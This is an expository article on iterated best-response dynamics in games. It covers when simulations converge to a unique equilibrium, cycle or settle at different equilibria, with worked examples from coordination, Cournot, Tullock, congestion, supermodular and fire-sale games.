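# Whether iterated best-response dynamics in multi-agent simulations converge to a unique equilibrium, and how to test for metastable states

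## Games, best responses and what it means for a simulation to settle

In game theory, a best-response dynamic is a process in which agents repeatedly switch to whatever action serves them best against what the other agents are currently doing. Antoine Augustin Cournot described one in 1838 for firms choosing how much to produce, and researchers have since applied the idea to auctions, job scheduling and network formation. It is also one of the simplest ways to program agents that adapt to one another. A simulation built on it may settle on the same outcome every time, settle on different outcomes in different runs, or cycle through the same few outcomes forever. If the agents sometimes make mistakes, the simulation can also stay near a metastable outcome, which lasts long enough to seem final to an observer before the simulation moves away from it.

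### A game and its equilibria

A game consists of a finite set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and payoffs. A payoff is a number that an agent wants to be large, and it depends on every agent's actions. In *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning*, Wicks and Greenwald (2012) give an example in which two agents each choose between the DVORAK and QWERTY keyboard layouts. They earn 5 each if both choose DVORAK, 4 each if both choose QWERTY, and nothing if their choices differ. A profile is a combination of actions, one for each agent. This game has four profiles, and DVORAK/QWERTY means that the first agent has DVORAK and the second has QWERTY.

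A best response is an action that gives an agent its highest payoff against the others' current actions. If its partner uses QWERTY, an agent's best response is QWERTY, which earns 4, while DVORAK earns 0. A pure Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every agent is playing a best response, so no agent can gain by changing only its own action. The keyboard game has two, one for each layout. Both agents would be better off at DVORAK/DVORAK, but QWERTY/QWERTY is still an equilibrium because an agent that switches alone drops from 4 to 0.

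Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two agents each show one side of a coin, and the first wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Whichever sides they show, one agent would have done better by showing the other side. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each agent chooses its action at random, and no agent can raise its expected payoff by changing its own probabilities. Matching pennies has such an equilibrium, in which both agents show heads half the time. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, pure or mixed.

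Besides its two pure equilibria, the keyboard game has a mixed one. Each agent picks DVORAK with probability 4/9, which makes the two layouts equally good for the other agent (5 × 4/9 = 4 × 5/9) and earns each of them about 2.2, less than either pure equilibrium does. A claim that a game has a unique equilibrium is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether mixed equilibria are counted. Pure equilibria matter most for best-response dynamics because each agent holds one definite action at a time, so the process can come to rest only at a pure equilibrium.

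### Who moves when

The definition of the dynamic doesn't specify who updates at each step, and that choice matters a great deal. Agents can update simultaneously, each responding to the previous profile, or one at a time. For one-at-a-time updating, *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a fixed rotation, which it calls the clockwork order, with a random order, in which one agent is drawn by lot at each step. An agent whose action is already a best response keeps it.

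A best-response graph has one point for each profile and an arrow for each best-response move by a single agent. In the graph of the keyboard game, no arrow leaves DVORAK/DVORAK or QWERTY/QWERTY. These points are sinks, which the process can enter but not leave. Two arrows leave each mismatched point. From DVORAK/QWERTY, a move by the first agent leads to QWERTY/QWERTY and a move by the second leads to DVORAK/DVORAK, so the process settles after one move, on the layout of the agent that did not move. Under the random order, the two outcomes are equally likely.

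In matching pennies, the four points of the graph form a single loop with no sink, the smallest example of a best-response cycle. From heads/heads, the second agent switches to tails and the first follows. The second then switches back to heads and the first follows again, returning the process to heads/heads. Since only one agent at each point has a reason to move, all three playing orders trace the same loop, though the random one pauses along the way. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that when a learning program that can only hold definite actions shows a flat learning curve in this game, the curve is evidence of cycling, not convergence. The curve can be flat during cycling because the first agent's payoffs alternate between 1 and −1 and average zero.

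Such loops are common. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, observe that best-response dynamics frequently cycle for ever instead of settling, and they treat cycles and pure equilibria together as the sinks of a game. (Their diagrams need some care from a reader used to the graph above. The points are single actions and not profiles, so that a pure equilibrium appears as a loop of two arrows.)

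Simultaneous updating can cycle even when the graph has no loop. Suppose the keyboard game starts at DVORAK/QWERTY and both agents respond at once. Each adopts the layout the other is giving up, so they move to QWERTY/DVORAK, and the next round takes them back. This repeats forever, although either agent switching alone would reach an equilibrium. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) shows the same difference between one-at-a-time and simultaneous updating in a richer setting, where neighbours in a network propose to each other how often to interact. It proves that one-at-a-time best responses always converge there, and constructs a case in which simultaneous best responses return to their starting point every second round.

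Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, point out that this kind of alternation reveals where the equilibria are. Suppose two agents alternate between the profiles (a, b) and (a′, b′). Then a′ is the first agent's best response to b, because the first agent switches to a′ when the second is playing b. Likewise, b is the second agent's best response to a′, because the second agent switches back to b when the first is playing a′. So (a′, b) is an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so is (a, b′).

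### Four separate questions

*Structured Coordination Games on Planar Graphs* (2026) notes that if a sequence of best responses converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, since every agent is then playing a best response. But an equilibrium can exist without the process ever reaching it. This leaves four separate questions: whether a pure equilibrium exists, whether there is only one, whether the process reaches one, and whether all starting points and all sequences of random draws lead to the same one.

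The first two depend only on the game, while the other two also depend on the order of play. Garrido-Merchán makes much the same distinction between finding the fixed points of a game and describing the trajectory of a learning process, and notes that the answers differ even when the game is identical.

A game with only one equilibrium can still have more than one outcome, so answering the second question does not answer the fourth. Heinrich and colleagues give an example with three agents, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium. Play must eventually reach that equilibrium if the agents update in random order, but in clockwork order it can cycle forever through four other profiles from a suitable start.

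A simple game of this kind has three agents, A, B and C, each with the actions 0 and 1. An agent earns 1 for the action it prefers and 0 for the other. The preferences are as follows.

- A prefers 0 if B plays 1 and C plays 0. Otherwise A prefers 1.
- While A plays 1, B prefers to differ from C, and C prefers to match B. This is matching pennies again.
- While A plays 0, B prefers 1 and C prefers 0, whatever the other does.

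The only pure equilibrium is 010 (the digits give the actions of A, B and C in that order). In the clockwork order, starting from 100 with A first, A stays put, B moves the process to 110, C moves it to 111, A stays put again, B moves it to 101, and C moves it back to 100. At 110, A would reach the equilibrium by switching to 0, but it is always C's turn there. Six of the eight possible starts end in this loop. The random order reaches 010 from every start with probability one, because it eventually picks A when the process is at 110. The simultaneous order does worst, since it ends up alternating between 110 and 011 from every start except 010.

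| Game and playing order | Does a pure equilibrium exist? | Is there only one? | Does every run reach one? | Do all runs end at the same one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, any order | No | – | No | – |
| Keyboard game, simultaneous | Yes | No | No | No |
| Keyboard game, random | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Three-agent game, clockwork | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Three-agent game, random | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

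The "yes" in the second column holds only for pure equilibria. If A plays 1 while B and C each toss a fair coin, none of the three can gain by changing strategy, so the three-agent game also has a mixed equilibrium.

### The simulation as a Markov chain

When the playing order is random or players make random mistakes, the natural description of the process is a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) show in *Techniques to Understand Computer Simulations* that many well-known social simulations fit this description, and identify the choice of what to include in the state as the crucial step. For the keyboard game under the random order, the profile alone can serve as the state. From DVORAK/QWERTY, the chain moves to one of the two matched profiles, each with probability one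 half, and stays there. A state that the chain can never leave is called an absorbing state.

Under the clockwork order, the profile alone does not determine the next profile, so the state must also record whose turn it is. In the three-agent game, the profile 110 leads to the equilibrium if A moves next and into the loop if C moves next.

Memory enlarges the state in the same way. Suppose that the two keyboard users respond to what the partner did over the last three rounds instead of only the latest one. DVORAK is then the better choice only if the partner used it in at least two of the three. If both agents start with a history of two rounds on QWERTY followed by one on DVORAK, the latest round alone looks like an equilibrium on DVORAK, but both go back to QWERTY in the next round. The state therefore has to contain everything that the agents remember. *Conditional cooperation with longer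 memory* (2024) uses all possible histories of the last n rounds as its states. The number of states grows fast with memory. Two agents with two actions each can produce 4 different rounds, so a memory of four rounds gives 4⁴ = 256 histories. *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic* (2020) describes the same device in H. Peyton Young's classic 1993 model of how conventions form, where agents respond to a sample from a finite record of recent play and that record is the state.

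A run is one execution of the simulation. A starting number, the seed, determines all its random draws, so the same program with the same inputs and seed produces the same run. A different seed may give a different result, and Izquierdo and colleagues stress that one run can reveal little about a model that involves chance. In their example, two agents learn by trial and error in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. From one starting point, the process ends in permanent cooperation with probability 0.635 and in permanent defection with probability 0.365.

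Absorption can also be slow. The textbook chapter *Analysis of these models* describes 100 agents who copy neighbours with higher payoffs in a coordination game. The population is bound to become uniform eventually, but if it starts evenly split, the probability that everyone has adopted the better action after 500 revisions is only about 7 per cent.

Suppose that in the keyboard game, under the random order, the agent whose turn it is plays its best response nine times in ten and the other action one time in ten. (Finer models, such as logit dynamics, make mistakes rarer the more payoff they lose.) No state is absorbing any more, and the chain keeps moving among all four profiles. Its stationary distribution, the long-run share of time it spends in each state, is 45 per cent at each of the two equilibria and 5 per cent at each mismatch. The process is ergodic, meaning that its long-run averages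 are the same from every starting point and for practically every seed, so one sufficiently long run is enough to estimate them. Without mistakes the keyboard game is not ergodic, because one run settles permanently on DVORAK and another on QWERTY. The run must be longer when mistakes are rarer. If they happen once in a million steps, the chain is still ergodic, but a run of ten thousand steps will almost always look as if it had stopped for good.

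The word "ergodic" has more than one meaning in the literature. Many writers on Markov chains, including Izquierdo and colleagues, reserve it for chains that can get from any state to any other and are not periodic. Matching pennies with simultaneous updating fails the second condition. It spends a quarter of its time in each profile wherever it starts, so its long-run averages are well defined, but its profile at any given step, however late, still depends on where it started.

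Statisticians also apply the word to time series, such as the sequence of numbers a simulation outputs. A stationary series, one whose statistical properties do not change over time, is ergodic if averages over a single long stretch of it converge to the averages over all possible runs. This is a property of the quantity being measured, and it can differ from the property of the underlying chain. For example, in the keyboard game without mistakes, under the random order, the series recording the first agent's layout soon becomes a flat line in each run, at DVORAK for some seeds and at QWERTY for others. A series recording only whether the two agents agree ends in the same flat line in every run, even though the runs have gone to different equilibria.

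## When all starting points lead to one equilibrium

In some games every run ends at the same equilibrium, whatever its starting point. The reasons are easiest to see when actions are numbers, because we can then measure the distance between two profiles. In Cournot's model, for example, several firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to make. The price is a minus the total output, and each unit costs c to make. A firm that makes q units while its rivals make R in total earns a profit of q(a − c − R − q). Its best response is the output that maximizes this profit, which is q = (a − c − R)/2, or zero if R exceeds a − c.

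Suppose a − c = 120. With two firms, the only equilibrium is for each to produce 40, since the best response to 40 is (120 − 40)/2 = 40. If both start at 0 and update simultaneously, their outputs go to 60, 30, 45, 37.5 and 41.25, alternating above and below 40 as they approach it.

### Best responses that shrink distances

The best-response map turns each profile into the profile of best responses to it, so applying it once amounts to one round of simultaneous updating. An equilibrium is a fixed point of the map, a profile that the map leaves unchanged. The map is a contraction if there is a number k below 1 such that it always brings two profiles closer together, to at most k times their previous distance. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that repeated application leads there from every start. (The set of profiles must have no missing points,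 which holds for closed intervals of numbers.)

There cannot be two fixed points, because the map would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place. The process converges because each round's movement is at most k times the previous round's. If the first round moves the profile by d, the total movement after round t is at most kᵗd/(1 − k), which is Banach's bound on the remaining error. In the two-firm example, distance is the largest difference in any one firm's output, and k is 1/2 because a firm's best response moves half a unit for each unit its rival moves. If both firms start at 0, the first movement is 60. After ten rounds, the bound is about 0.12 and the actual error is about 0.04.

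Another form of the bound uses only the latest movement. If the last round moved the profile by m, the equilibrium lies within km/(1 − k) of the present profile. A simulation that stops once the actions barely change can therefore still be far from equilibrium if k is close to 1. With k = 1/2, a last movement of 0.01 puts the equilibrium within 0.01, but with k = 0.99 the equilibrium could be almost 1 away.

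Hefti (2014), in *The relationship between stability and uniqueness in models*, describes a simple check that sums, for each agent, the absolute slopes of its best response with respect to each other agent's action. If every agent's sum is below 1 at an equilibrium, simultaneous updating converges to it from nearby starts. If the sums stay below some k < 1 at every profile, the best-response map is a contraction, and updating converges to the same equilibrium from any start. Agents can then update in any order, as long as every agent keeps updating. Each update leaves an agent at most k times as far from its equilibrium action as the farthest agent was before, so once all agents have updated, the largest distance is at most k times its earlier value.

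### Ruling out actions step by step

An action is dominated if another action earns the agent strictly more whatever the others do. With two Cournot firms, 60 dominates every larger output, because 60 is the best response even to a rival that makes nothing. If neither firm makes more than 60, then 30 dominates every smaller output. Removing those outputs rules out anything above 45, then anything below 37.5, and so on until only 40 is left. A game is dominance-solvable if repeatedly removing dominated actions leaves a single profile.

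Best-response dynamics follow the same steps because a best response is never dominated. Once every agent has updated, nobody is playing an action that the first step rules out. Agents then respond only to surviving actions, so after everyone has updated again, nobody is playing an action that the second step rules out. *Best response adaptation under dominance solvability* (Kukushkin, 2007) shows that in finite games this process takes a finite number of moves, whether agents update simultaneously or one at a time in any order that leaves nobody out.

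For some games the converse also holds. Moulin (1984), in *Dominance solvability and Cournot stability*, studied games in which each action is a number from an interval and each payoff has a single peak. Borgers and Janssen (1995), in *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games*, build on this work to show that in their Cournot model, play converges to the equilibrium from every starting point exactly when the game is dominance-solvable.

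A unique equilibrium is enough for dominance solvability when best responses rise with the others' actions, as in supermodular games. When they fall, as in Cournot competition, *A fixed point characterization of the dominance-solvability of lattice games* (2007) gives a stricter criterion: two rounds of simultaneous best responses must have only one fixed point. A game with one equilibrium can fail this criterion only if simultaneous updating can alternate between two other profiles.

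### Rosen's condition

J. B. Rosen's 1965 condition, diagonal strict concavity, applies to the slopes of payoffs and not to best responses. Let gᵢ(x) be the rate at which agent i's payoff rises when it increases its own action at profile x, and suppose each payoff is concave in the agent's own action. The condition requires fixed positive weights rᵢ such that, for any two different profiles x and y,

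Σ rᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)(gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y)) < 0.

Roughly, the further the agents move in some direction, the weaker their combined incentive to keep going.

The inequality allows at most one equilibrium. If x and y were two different equilibria, no agent could gain at x by moving towards yᵢ, so (yᵢ − xᵢ)gᵢ(x) would be zero or negative. The same would hold at y for (xᵢ − yᵢ)gᵢ(y). Together these would make every term of the sum zero or positive, which contradicts the inequality.

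The condition also guarantees that a gradient process converges. In this process, each agent continuously changes its action at the rate rᵢgᵢ, in the direction that increases its own payoff. If y is the equilibrium, the inequality implies that the squared distance between x and y keeps falling.

Cournot competition satisfies Rosen's condition for any number of firms. In this game, gᵢ is 120 minus total output minus firm i's own output. If two profiles differ by dᵢ for each firm and by D in total, the sum with equal weights is −D² − Σdᵢ², which is negative. The equilibrium is therefore unique, and the gradient process converges to it. But the condition does not guarantee convergence when firms jump to their best responses simultaneously.

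### One equilibrium, but no convergence

R. D. Theocharis showed in 1960 that such firms can fail to converge. With n firms, each firm's equilibrium output is 120/(n + 1). If every firm produces e too much, each firm's rivals together produce (n − 1)e too much, so its best response is (n − 1)e/2 too low. One round thus multiplies a shared error by −(n − 1)/2. Errors that sum to zero across the firms halve each round, because if a firm is e too high, its rivals together are e too low, and its best response is e/2 too high. The multipliers 1/2 and −(n − 1)/2 are the eigenvalues of the best-response map.

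In the linear Cournot game, convergence depends on the factor that multiplies a shared error each round. With two firms the factor is −1/2, so they converge. With three it is −1, so the error keeps changing sign without shrinking. Three firms that each start at an output of 20 alternate between 40 and 20, around the equilibrium of 30. With four or more firms, the error grows. Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz point out in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered* that the Swedish economist Tord Palander had published the argument in 1939.

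With four firms, the equilibrium is 24 each. If all four start at 20, each firm's rivals make 60 in total, so every firm moves to 30. The rivals' total is then 90, so every firm moves to 15, then to 37.5, 3.75 and about 54.4. The differences from equilibrium are −4, 6, −9, 13.5, −20.25 and about 30.4, each −1.5 times the one before. At 54.4, the rivals' total is more than 120, so every firm stops producing. Since its rivals now make nothing, each firm then makes 60, and outputs alternate between 0 and 60 forever.

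The firms' outputs converge if they take turns adjusting. From the same start, the first firm moves to 30, the second to 25, the third to 22.5 and the fourth to 21.25. By the end of the third rotation, all four are within 0.75 of the equilibrium output of 24. Each firm responds to the previous firm's change, so the four don't all correct the same error at once. Taking turns works for any number of firms because linear Cournot competition has a potential function, a quantity that rises whenever any one firm improves its own profit.

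For five or more firms with equal costs, Cánovas and colleagues prove that simultaneous updating ends in the cycle between zero and (a − c)/2 from every start, except those whose total output exactly equals the equilibrium total. From those starts, the firms' deviations from equilibrium sum to zero, and each halves every round. With four firms, a start that narrowly misses the equilibrium total can appear to converge. If the firms start at 30, 30, 18 and 18.001, the total is 0.001 too high. All four outputs are within 0.1 of the equilibrium from round 6 to round 14, but then they move away, and by round 30 they are alternating between 0 and 60. Stopping the simulation at round 10 would give the correct equilibrium but wrongly suggest that it is stable.

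The deletion procedure also fails with three or more firms. The first step still rules out outputs above 60, but a firm's best response is zero if two rivals make 60 each, so no more outputs can be ruled out and every output from 0 to 60 survives. Borgers and Janssen trace this to adding firms while demand stays fixed, which makes the equilibrium unstable. If the number of customers grows with the number of firms and marginal costs are rising, stability in large markets depends on the cobweb process, in which producers base their next output on the current price. The Cournot game is dominance-solvable if that process converges from every starting point.

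### Moving only part of the way

Simultaneous updating overshoots because each firm makes the whole correction. If each firm instead moves only a fraction f of the way to its best response, a shared error is multiplied each round by (1 − f) − f(n − 1)/2 = 1 − f(n + 1)/2, so it shrinks as long as f is below 4/(n + 1). Errors that cancel out across firms are multiplied by 1 − f/2, so they shrink too.

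| Firms | Equilibrium output of each | Shared error multiplied by (full steps) | Fractions f that converge near equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | −0.5 | Any, including full steps |
| 3 | 30 | −1 | Below 1 |
| 4 | 24 | −1.5 | Below 0.8 |
| 9 | 12 | −4 | Below 0.4 |

If four firms each start at 20 and move halfway to their best response every round, they go to 25, then 23.75, then 24.06. A step size that works for a few agents can therefore fail with more, even though the rules of the game are the same.

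Partial adjustment does not help when best responses keep moving agents away from equilibrium in the same direction. Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan (2018), in *An Adjustment Process-based Algorithm with Error Bounds for Approximating a Nash Equilibrium*, give an example in which one agent's best response is twice the other's action, and the other's is three times the first's. The only equilibrium is at zero. If the agents take turns, each full round multiplies the first agent's action by 6, and smaller steps only slow the movement away from zero. Their proposed algorithm steps away from the best response, which in this example can cut the error to a quarter each time. This can compute an equilibrium, but it hardly describes how agents pursuing their own interests would behave.

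### Tullock contests

A Tullock contest divides a prize among agents in proportion to their efforts, and each agent pays for its own effort. Bitcoin mining is a common example. If costs are convex, meaning that each additional unit of effort costs at least as much as the last, the contest has exactly one equilibrium, pure or mixed. Whether best responses lead to it depends on how similar the agents are.

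*Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) proves that identical agents who move one at a time converge to equilibrium under any order that lets everyone keep moving. For two such agents, the number of steps needed to come within ε of equilibrium grows only like log log(1/ε), because each step roughly squares the error. This happens because each best-response curve is flat at the equilibrium, so a small error by one agent hardly affects the other. With linear costs, scaled so that the equilibrium effort is 1, the best response to an effort v is 2√v − v. Starting from 0.25, the next efforts are 0.75, 0.982 and 0.99992.

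With three or more agents, the best-response curves slope downwards at the equilibrium, and the error shrinks only by a proportion at a time. Ghosh shows that if each mover is drawn at random with equal probability, the number of steps grows no faster than n² log(n) log(n/(εδ)), where δ is the accepted probability of failure. In the worst case, any order of moves needs at least about n + log(1/ε)/log(n) steps. If agents with linear costs instead update simultaneously, each round multiplies a small shared error by about −(n − 2)/2. For four agents this factor is −1, and they still converge from nearby starts, but very slowly. If all four begin 10 per cent above the equilibrium, they are still 9.9 per cent above it two rounds later. With five or more agents, small shared errors grow.

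When the agents differ, even taking turns can fail to converge. Suppose each unit of effort reduces agent A's payoff by 1 and agent B's by β, with β > 1. Near the equilibrium, A raises its effort by (β − 1)/2 for each extra unit from B, while B cuts its effort by (β − 1)/(2β) for each extra unit from A. After both have moved, a small deviation from equilibrium is multiplied by −(β − 1)²/(4β). The magnitude of this factor exceeds 1 when β is above about 5.83. A then keeps responding to B's increases by raising its own effort, and B keeps backing off in response, so they never settle.

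Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024), in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, prove that gradual adjustment converges in these contests. In their continuous process, each agent moves towards its best response at a speed equal to the remaining distance. They add up what each agent could still gain by switching to its best response, and show that this total falls at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ. Adjustment in small discrete steps also converges if every agent has to make some minimum effort. So does play in which agents respond to the average of the others' past efforts, because that average moves by a smaller fraction each round.

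The safe step size depends on the game. Elkind and colleagues show that it must shrink at least in proportion to the number of agents and to the ratio between their marginal costs. When A and B update simultaneously, the largest fraction that converges near the equilibrium is 8β/(1 + β)², or about 0.66 when β is 10 and 0.08 when β is 100.

### How uniqueness and stability are related

An equilibrium is locally stable if the process returns to it from all nearby starting points. Hefti proves that a game with smooth payoffs and no equilibria at the limits of the action ranges has only one equilibrium if every equilibrium is locally stable under at least one of the standard processes. The reason is easiest to see when all the agents are alike. Symmetric equilibria are then the points where the curve of one agent's best response, plotted against the action that all the others share, crosses the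 diagonal. The curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, and at a stable equilibrium it crosses from above to below. Between two such crossings there must be one from below to above, and that equilibrium is unstable.

A unique equilibrium is not necessarily stable, and for games with identical agents Hefti finds that this gap between uniqueness and stability comes from simultaneous moves. Let s be the change in one agent's best response when one other agent raises its action by one unit. With N agents, simultaneous updating is locally stable if s lies between −1/(N − 1) and 1/(N − 1), and unstable if s lies beyond those limits. The range is −1 to 1/(N − 1) for the gradient process and for continuous adjustment, and Hefti's calculations give the same range for taking turns. Because the upper limits are equal, a unique symmetric equilibrium is stable under all of these processes when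 best responses rise with the others' actions. The lower limits are far apart when N is large. In Cournot competition s is −1/2, which is at the simultaneous limit for three firms and beyond it for four or more, but always inside the wider range.

Hefti shows that with fewer than seven identical agents, simultaneous updating also converges over the wider range if just one agent responds to what the others are about to do. Suppose one of the four Cournot firms does this and all four start at 20. Its output moves to 15, 26.25 and then 23.44, while each of the others moves to 30, 22.5 and then 24.38. All four converge to 24.

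But local stability does not guarantee convergence from every start. Cánovas and colleagues describe five firms with unequal costs. With outputs scaled up by 100, their values of a − c are 30, 30, 30, 50 and 70. In the only equilibrium, the fourth firm makes 10, the fifth makes 30 and the others make nothing, and simultaneous updating returns there from nearby starts. But if all five start at zero, they jump to 15, 15, 15, 25 and 35, then drop back to zero, and repeat this cycle forever. If only the fifth firm starts above zero, each starting output up to 20 produces a different two-round cycle. So a game with a single, locally stable equilibrium can still have infinitely many long-run outcomes.

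## When every run stops, but at different equilibria

In many games, every run of one-at-a-time best responses stops, but different runs stop at different equilibria. The keyboard game behaves this way under the random order. Where a run stops can depend on the starting profile, the order of moves and chance.

### Potential games

In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the standard proof that runs stop in finite potential games when agents move one at a time. A potential game, such as linear Cournot competition, has a potential function, which assigns each profile a number that rises whenever a single agent improves its own payoff. Every move therefore raises the potential, so the process can never return to a profile it has left. A finite game has finitely many profiles, so the moves must end, and they can end only at a pure Nash equilibrium. The argument works for any order of play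 that leaves nobody out, and for agents who make any improvement instead of the best one. It also shows that an equilibrium exists, because nobody can improve at the profile with the highest potential.

The best-known potential games are congestion games, in which agents choose resources such as roads, and the travel time on a road depends only on how many agents use it. Robert Rosenthal found their potential function in 1973. It is the negative of a sum over all the roads, in which each road contributes its travel time with one user, plus its travel time with two users, and so on up to the current number. When a driver switches, the sum loses the driver's old travel time and gains the new one, so it falls by exactly the time the driver saves.

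Suppose agents A and B can each drive over a shared bridge, which takes 1 minute if only one of them uses it and 10 minutes each if both do. Each can instead take a private detour, which takes 3 minutes for A and 6 minutes for B.

| A's route | B's route | A's minutes | B's minutes | Rosenthal's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Bridge | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Detour | Bridge | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Bridge | Detour | 1 | 6 | 7 |
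| Detour | Detour | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The two profiles with one driver on the bridge are equilibria. If both start on the bridge, whoever moves first takes the detour and the other stays. The drivers then spend 4 minutes in total if A moved first and 7 if B did. B cannot improve the worse outcome alone, because returning to the bridge would take 10 minutes instead of 6.

The proof fails if agents move simultaneously. Both drivers leave the bridge, then both come back, and this repeats forever. When both are on their detours, Rosenthal's sum would fall if either returned alone, but it rises from 9 to 11 when both return.

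Ties can keep a run from stopping even after it reaches an equilibrium. Suppose three drivers share two identical roads, each of which takes as many minutes as it has users. When two drivers are on one road and one is on the other, either driver on the busier road could switch and still take 2 minutes. If indifferent agents choose at random, the process keeps moving among six equilibria forever. It stops if agents keep an action that is already a best response. Rosenthal's sum stays constant during these moves. But a potential function that is only required to rise with strict improvements can fall when an indifferent agent switches, and the process can then cycle through profiles that are not equilibria.

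### When only some paths lead to an equilibrium

Under the random order, weak acyclicity is enough for convergence, and it is a weaker property than having a potential function. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every profile, some sequence of best responses by single agents leads to a pure Nash equilibrium, even if other sequences cycle. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* shows that this is equivalent to having a weak potential, a function that rises along at least one such sequence from each profile. It is also equivalent to having a scheduler, a rule that guarantees convergence by forbidding certain moves.

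When the update order is random, agents can reach an equilibrium without a scheduler choosing who moves. Suppose that from any profile, some sequence of at most L best responses leads to an equilibrium. If each of the n agents is equally likely to be drawn and best responses are unique, the next L draws follow such a sequence with probability at least 1/nᴸ. The probability of not reaching an equilibrium within kL draws is therefore at most (1 − 1/nᴸ)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows.

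The three-agent game in the first section is weakly acyclic. From 100, the random order reaches the equilibrium 010 after 15 draws on average, because each visit to 110 gives an even chance of leaving the loop. The clockwork order never leaves the loop. In larger games, the general bound of 1/nᴸ is of little use for estimating convergence time. With 20 agents and a path of ten moves, it is about one in ten trillion.

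Dindoš and Mezzetti (2006), in *Better-reply dynamics and global convergence to Nash equilibrium in aggregative games*, prove convergence without requiring a unique equilibrium. In the games they study, each agent chooses a number from an interval, and its payoff depends only on its own choice and the sum of all choices. At each step, a randomly drawn agent tries a random action and keeps it if its payoff improves. They assume that payoffs are single-peaked and that best responses fall by less than one unit for each unit the others add. Apart from some borderline cases, the process then converges to an equilibrium from every start if, at each equilibrium that is stable under a smooth adjustment process, the agents' best responses all rise or all fall with the others' actions. Different runs may converge to different equilibria.

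Linear Cournot competition satisfies these conditions for any number of firms, so random improvements converge even with four or more firms, when simultaneous best responses do not.

The condition on slopes matters because agents near an equilibrium who respond in opposite directions can keep pushing each other away from it. Dindoš and Mezzetti construct a game with two agents in which one best response falls and the other rises steeply. Its only equilibrium is at zero, but from almost every other starting point the process fails to converge and keeps returning to every part of the action space. If the same agents can choose only from a fine grid of actions, the process reaches an equilibrium with certainty, but the average time grows without limit as the grid becomes finer. Computers store numbers on a very fine grid, so a simulation of this game could be certain to stop eventually but take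 too long to do so in practice.

### Two runs that can prove uniqueness

In a supermodular game, or game with strategic complements, an agent gains more from raising its action when the others' actions are higher. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) gives bank runs, arms races and some kinds of price competition as examples. In a bank run, each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw.

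Suppose everyone starts at the highest possible action and all agents then repeatedly play best responses. In the first round nobody can go up, so the profile falls or stays where it is. Lower actions by the others lead to lower best responses, so it can only fall further in later rounds. It can never fall below an equilibrium, because agents facing actions at least as high as the equilibrium ones have best responses at least as high too. The run therefore descends to the highest equilibrium. By the same reasoning, a run from the lowest profile climbs to the lowest equilibrium. (If there are ties, the first run must use the highest best response and the second the lowest.)

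If the two runs end at the same profile, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and if they end at different profiles, it has at least two. Suppose two firms with no costs set prices between 0 and 30, and a firm charging p against a rival's price r sells 60 − 2p + r units. Its best response is (60 + r)/4. When both firms start at 30, their prices go to 22.5, 20.63, 20.16 and 20.04. When both start at 0, their prices go to 15, 18.75, 19.69 and 19.92. After four rounds, both prices in any equilibrium must lie between 19.92 and 20.04, and both runs are approaching 20.

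Milgrom and Roberts prove that these bounds also apply to mixed equilibria and to a wide class of learning processes, including best responses, play against the average of past actions, and Bayesian learning. If the two runs end at the same point, all of these processes converge to it from any start.

The check is valid only if the game is supermodular, which can depend on how the actions are ranked. Cournot competition between two firms becomes supermodular if one firm's outputs are ranked in reverse. This does not work for three firms, because at least two of them must have their outputs ranked the same way, and each of those two still cuts its output when the other raises its own.

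### Fire sales

*Equilibria and Convergence in Fire Sale Games* (Bertschinger, Hoefer and colleagues, 2023) studies a financial model in which best responses also rise with the others' actions. Each agent owns assets partly financed with debt and chooses what fraction to keep. Sales lower prices, which hurts everyone who holds the same assets. A regulator caps leverage, the ratio of an agent's risky assets to its equity, and an agent that cannot meet the cap must sell everything. If sellers receive the price after all sales, agents keep as much as the cap allows, and they can keep more when others keep more. Therefore, if nobody is selling at the start, repeated best responses lead to the equilibrium with the fewest sales, which is best for every agent. This holds whether the agents move simultaneously or one at a time.

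In one of the paper's examples, the cap is 2 and one of three agents starts slightly above it, at 2.11. That agent sells 30 per cent of its assets, which pushes another agent over the cap, and after nine moves all three have sold everything. One run is enough to prove that the equilibrium is unique, because the highest equilibrium is also the lowest possible profile.

Another example with three agents has a cap of 6.2 and two extreme equilibria. If every agent keeps all its assets, each has equity of 20. If every agent sells everything, prices fall to zero and each has equity of 10, but any agent that alone kept its assets would exceed the cap. Runs that start at either extreme therefore stay there. Runs that start between them can cycle forever if the agents update in the order 1, 3, 2. The cycle passes through six profiles in which one or two agents keep their assets, although each profile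 is one move away from an equilibrium.

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that such cycles are impossible with only two agents moving one at a time. Symmetry can also rule them out. *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* cites a 1995 proof by Michihiro Kandori and Rafael Rob that all best-response paths converge in finite, symmetric, strictly supermodular games.

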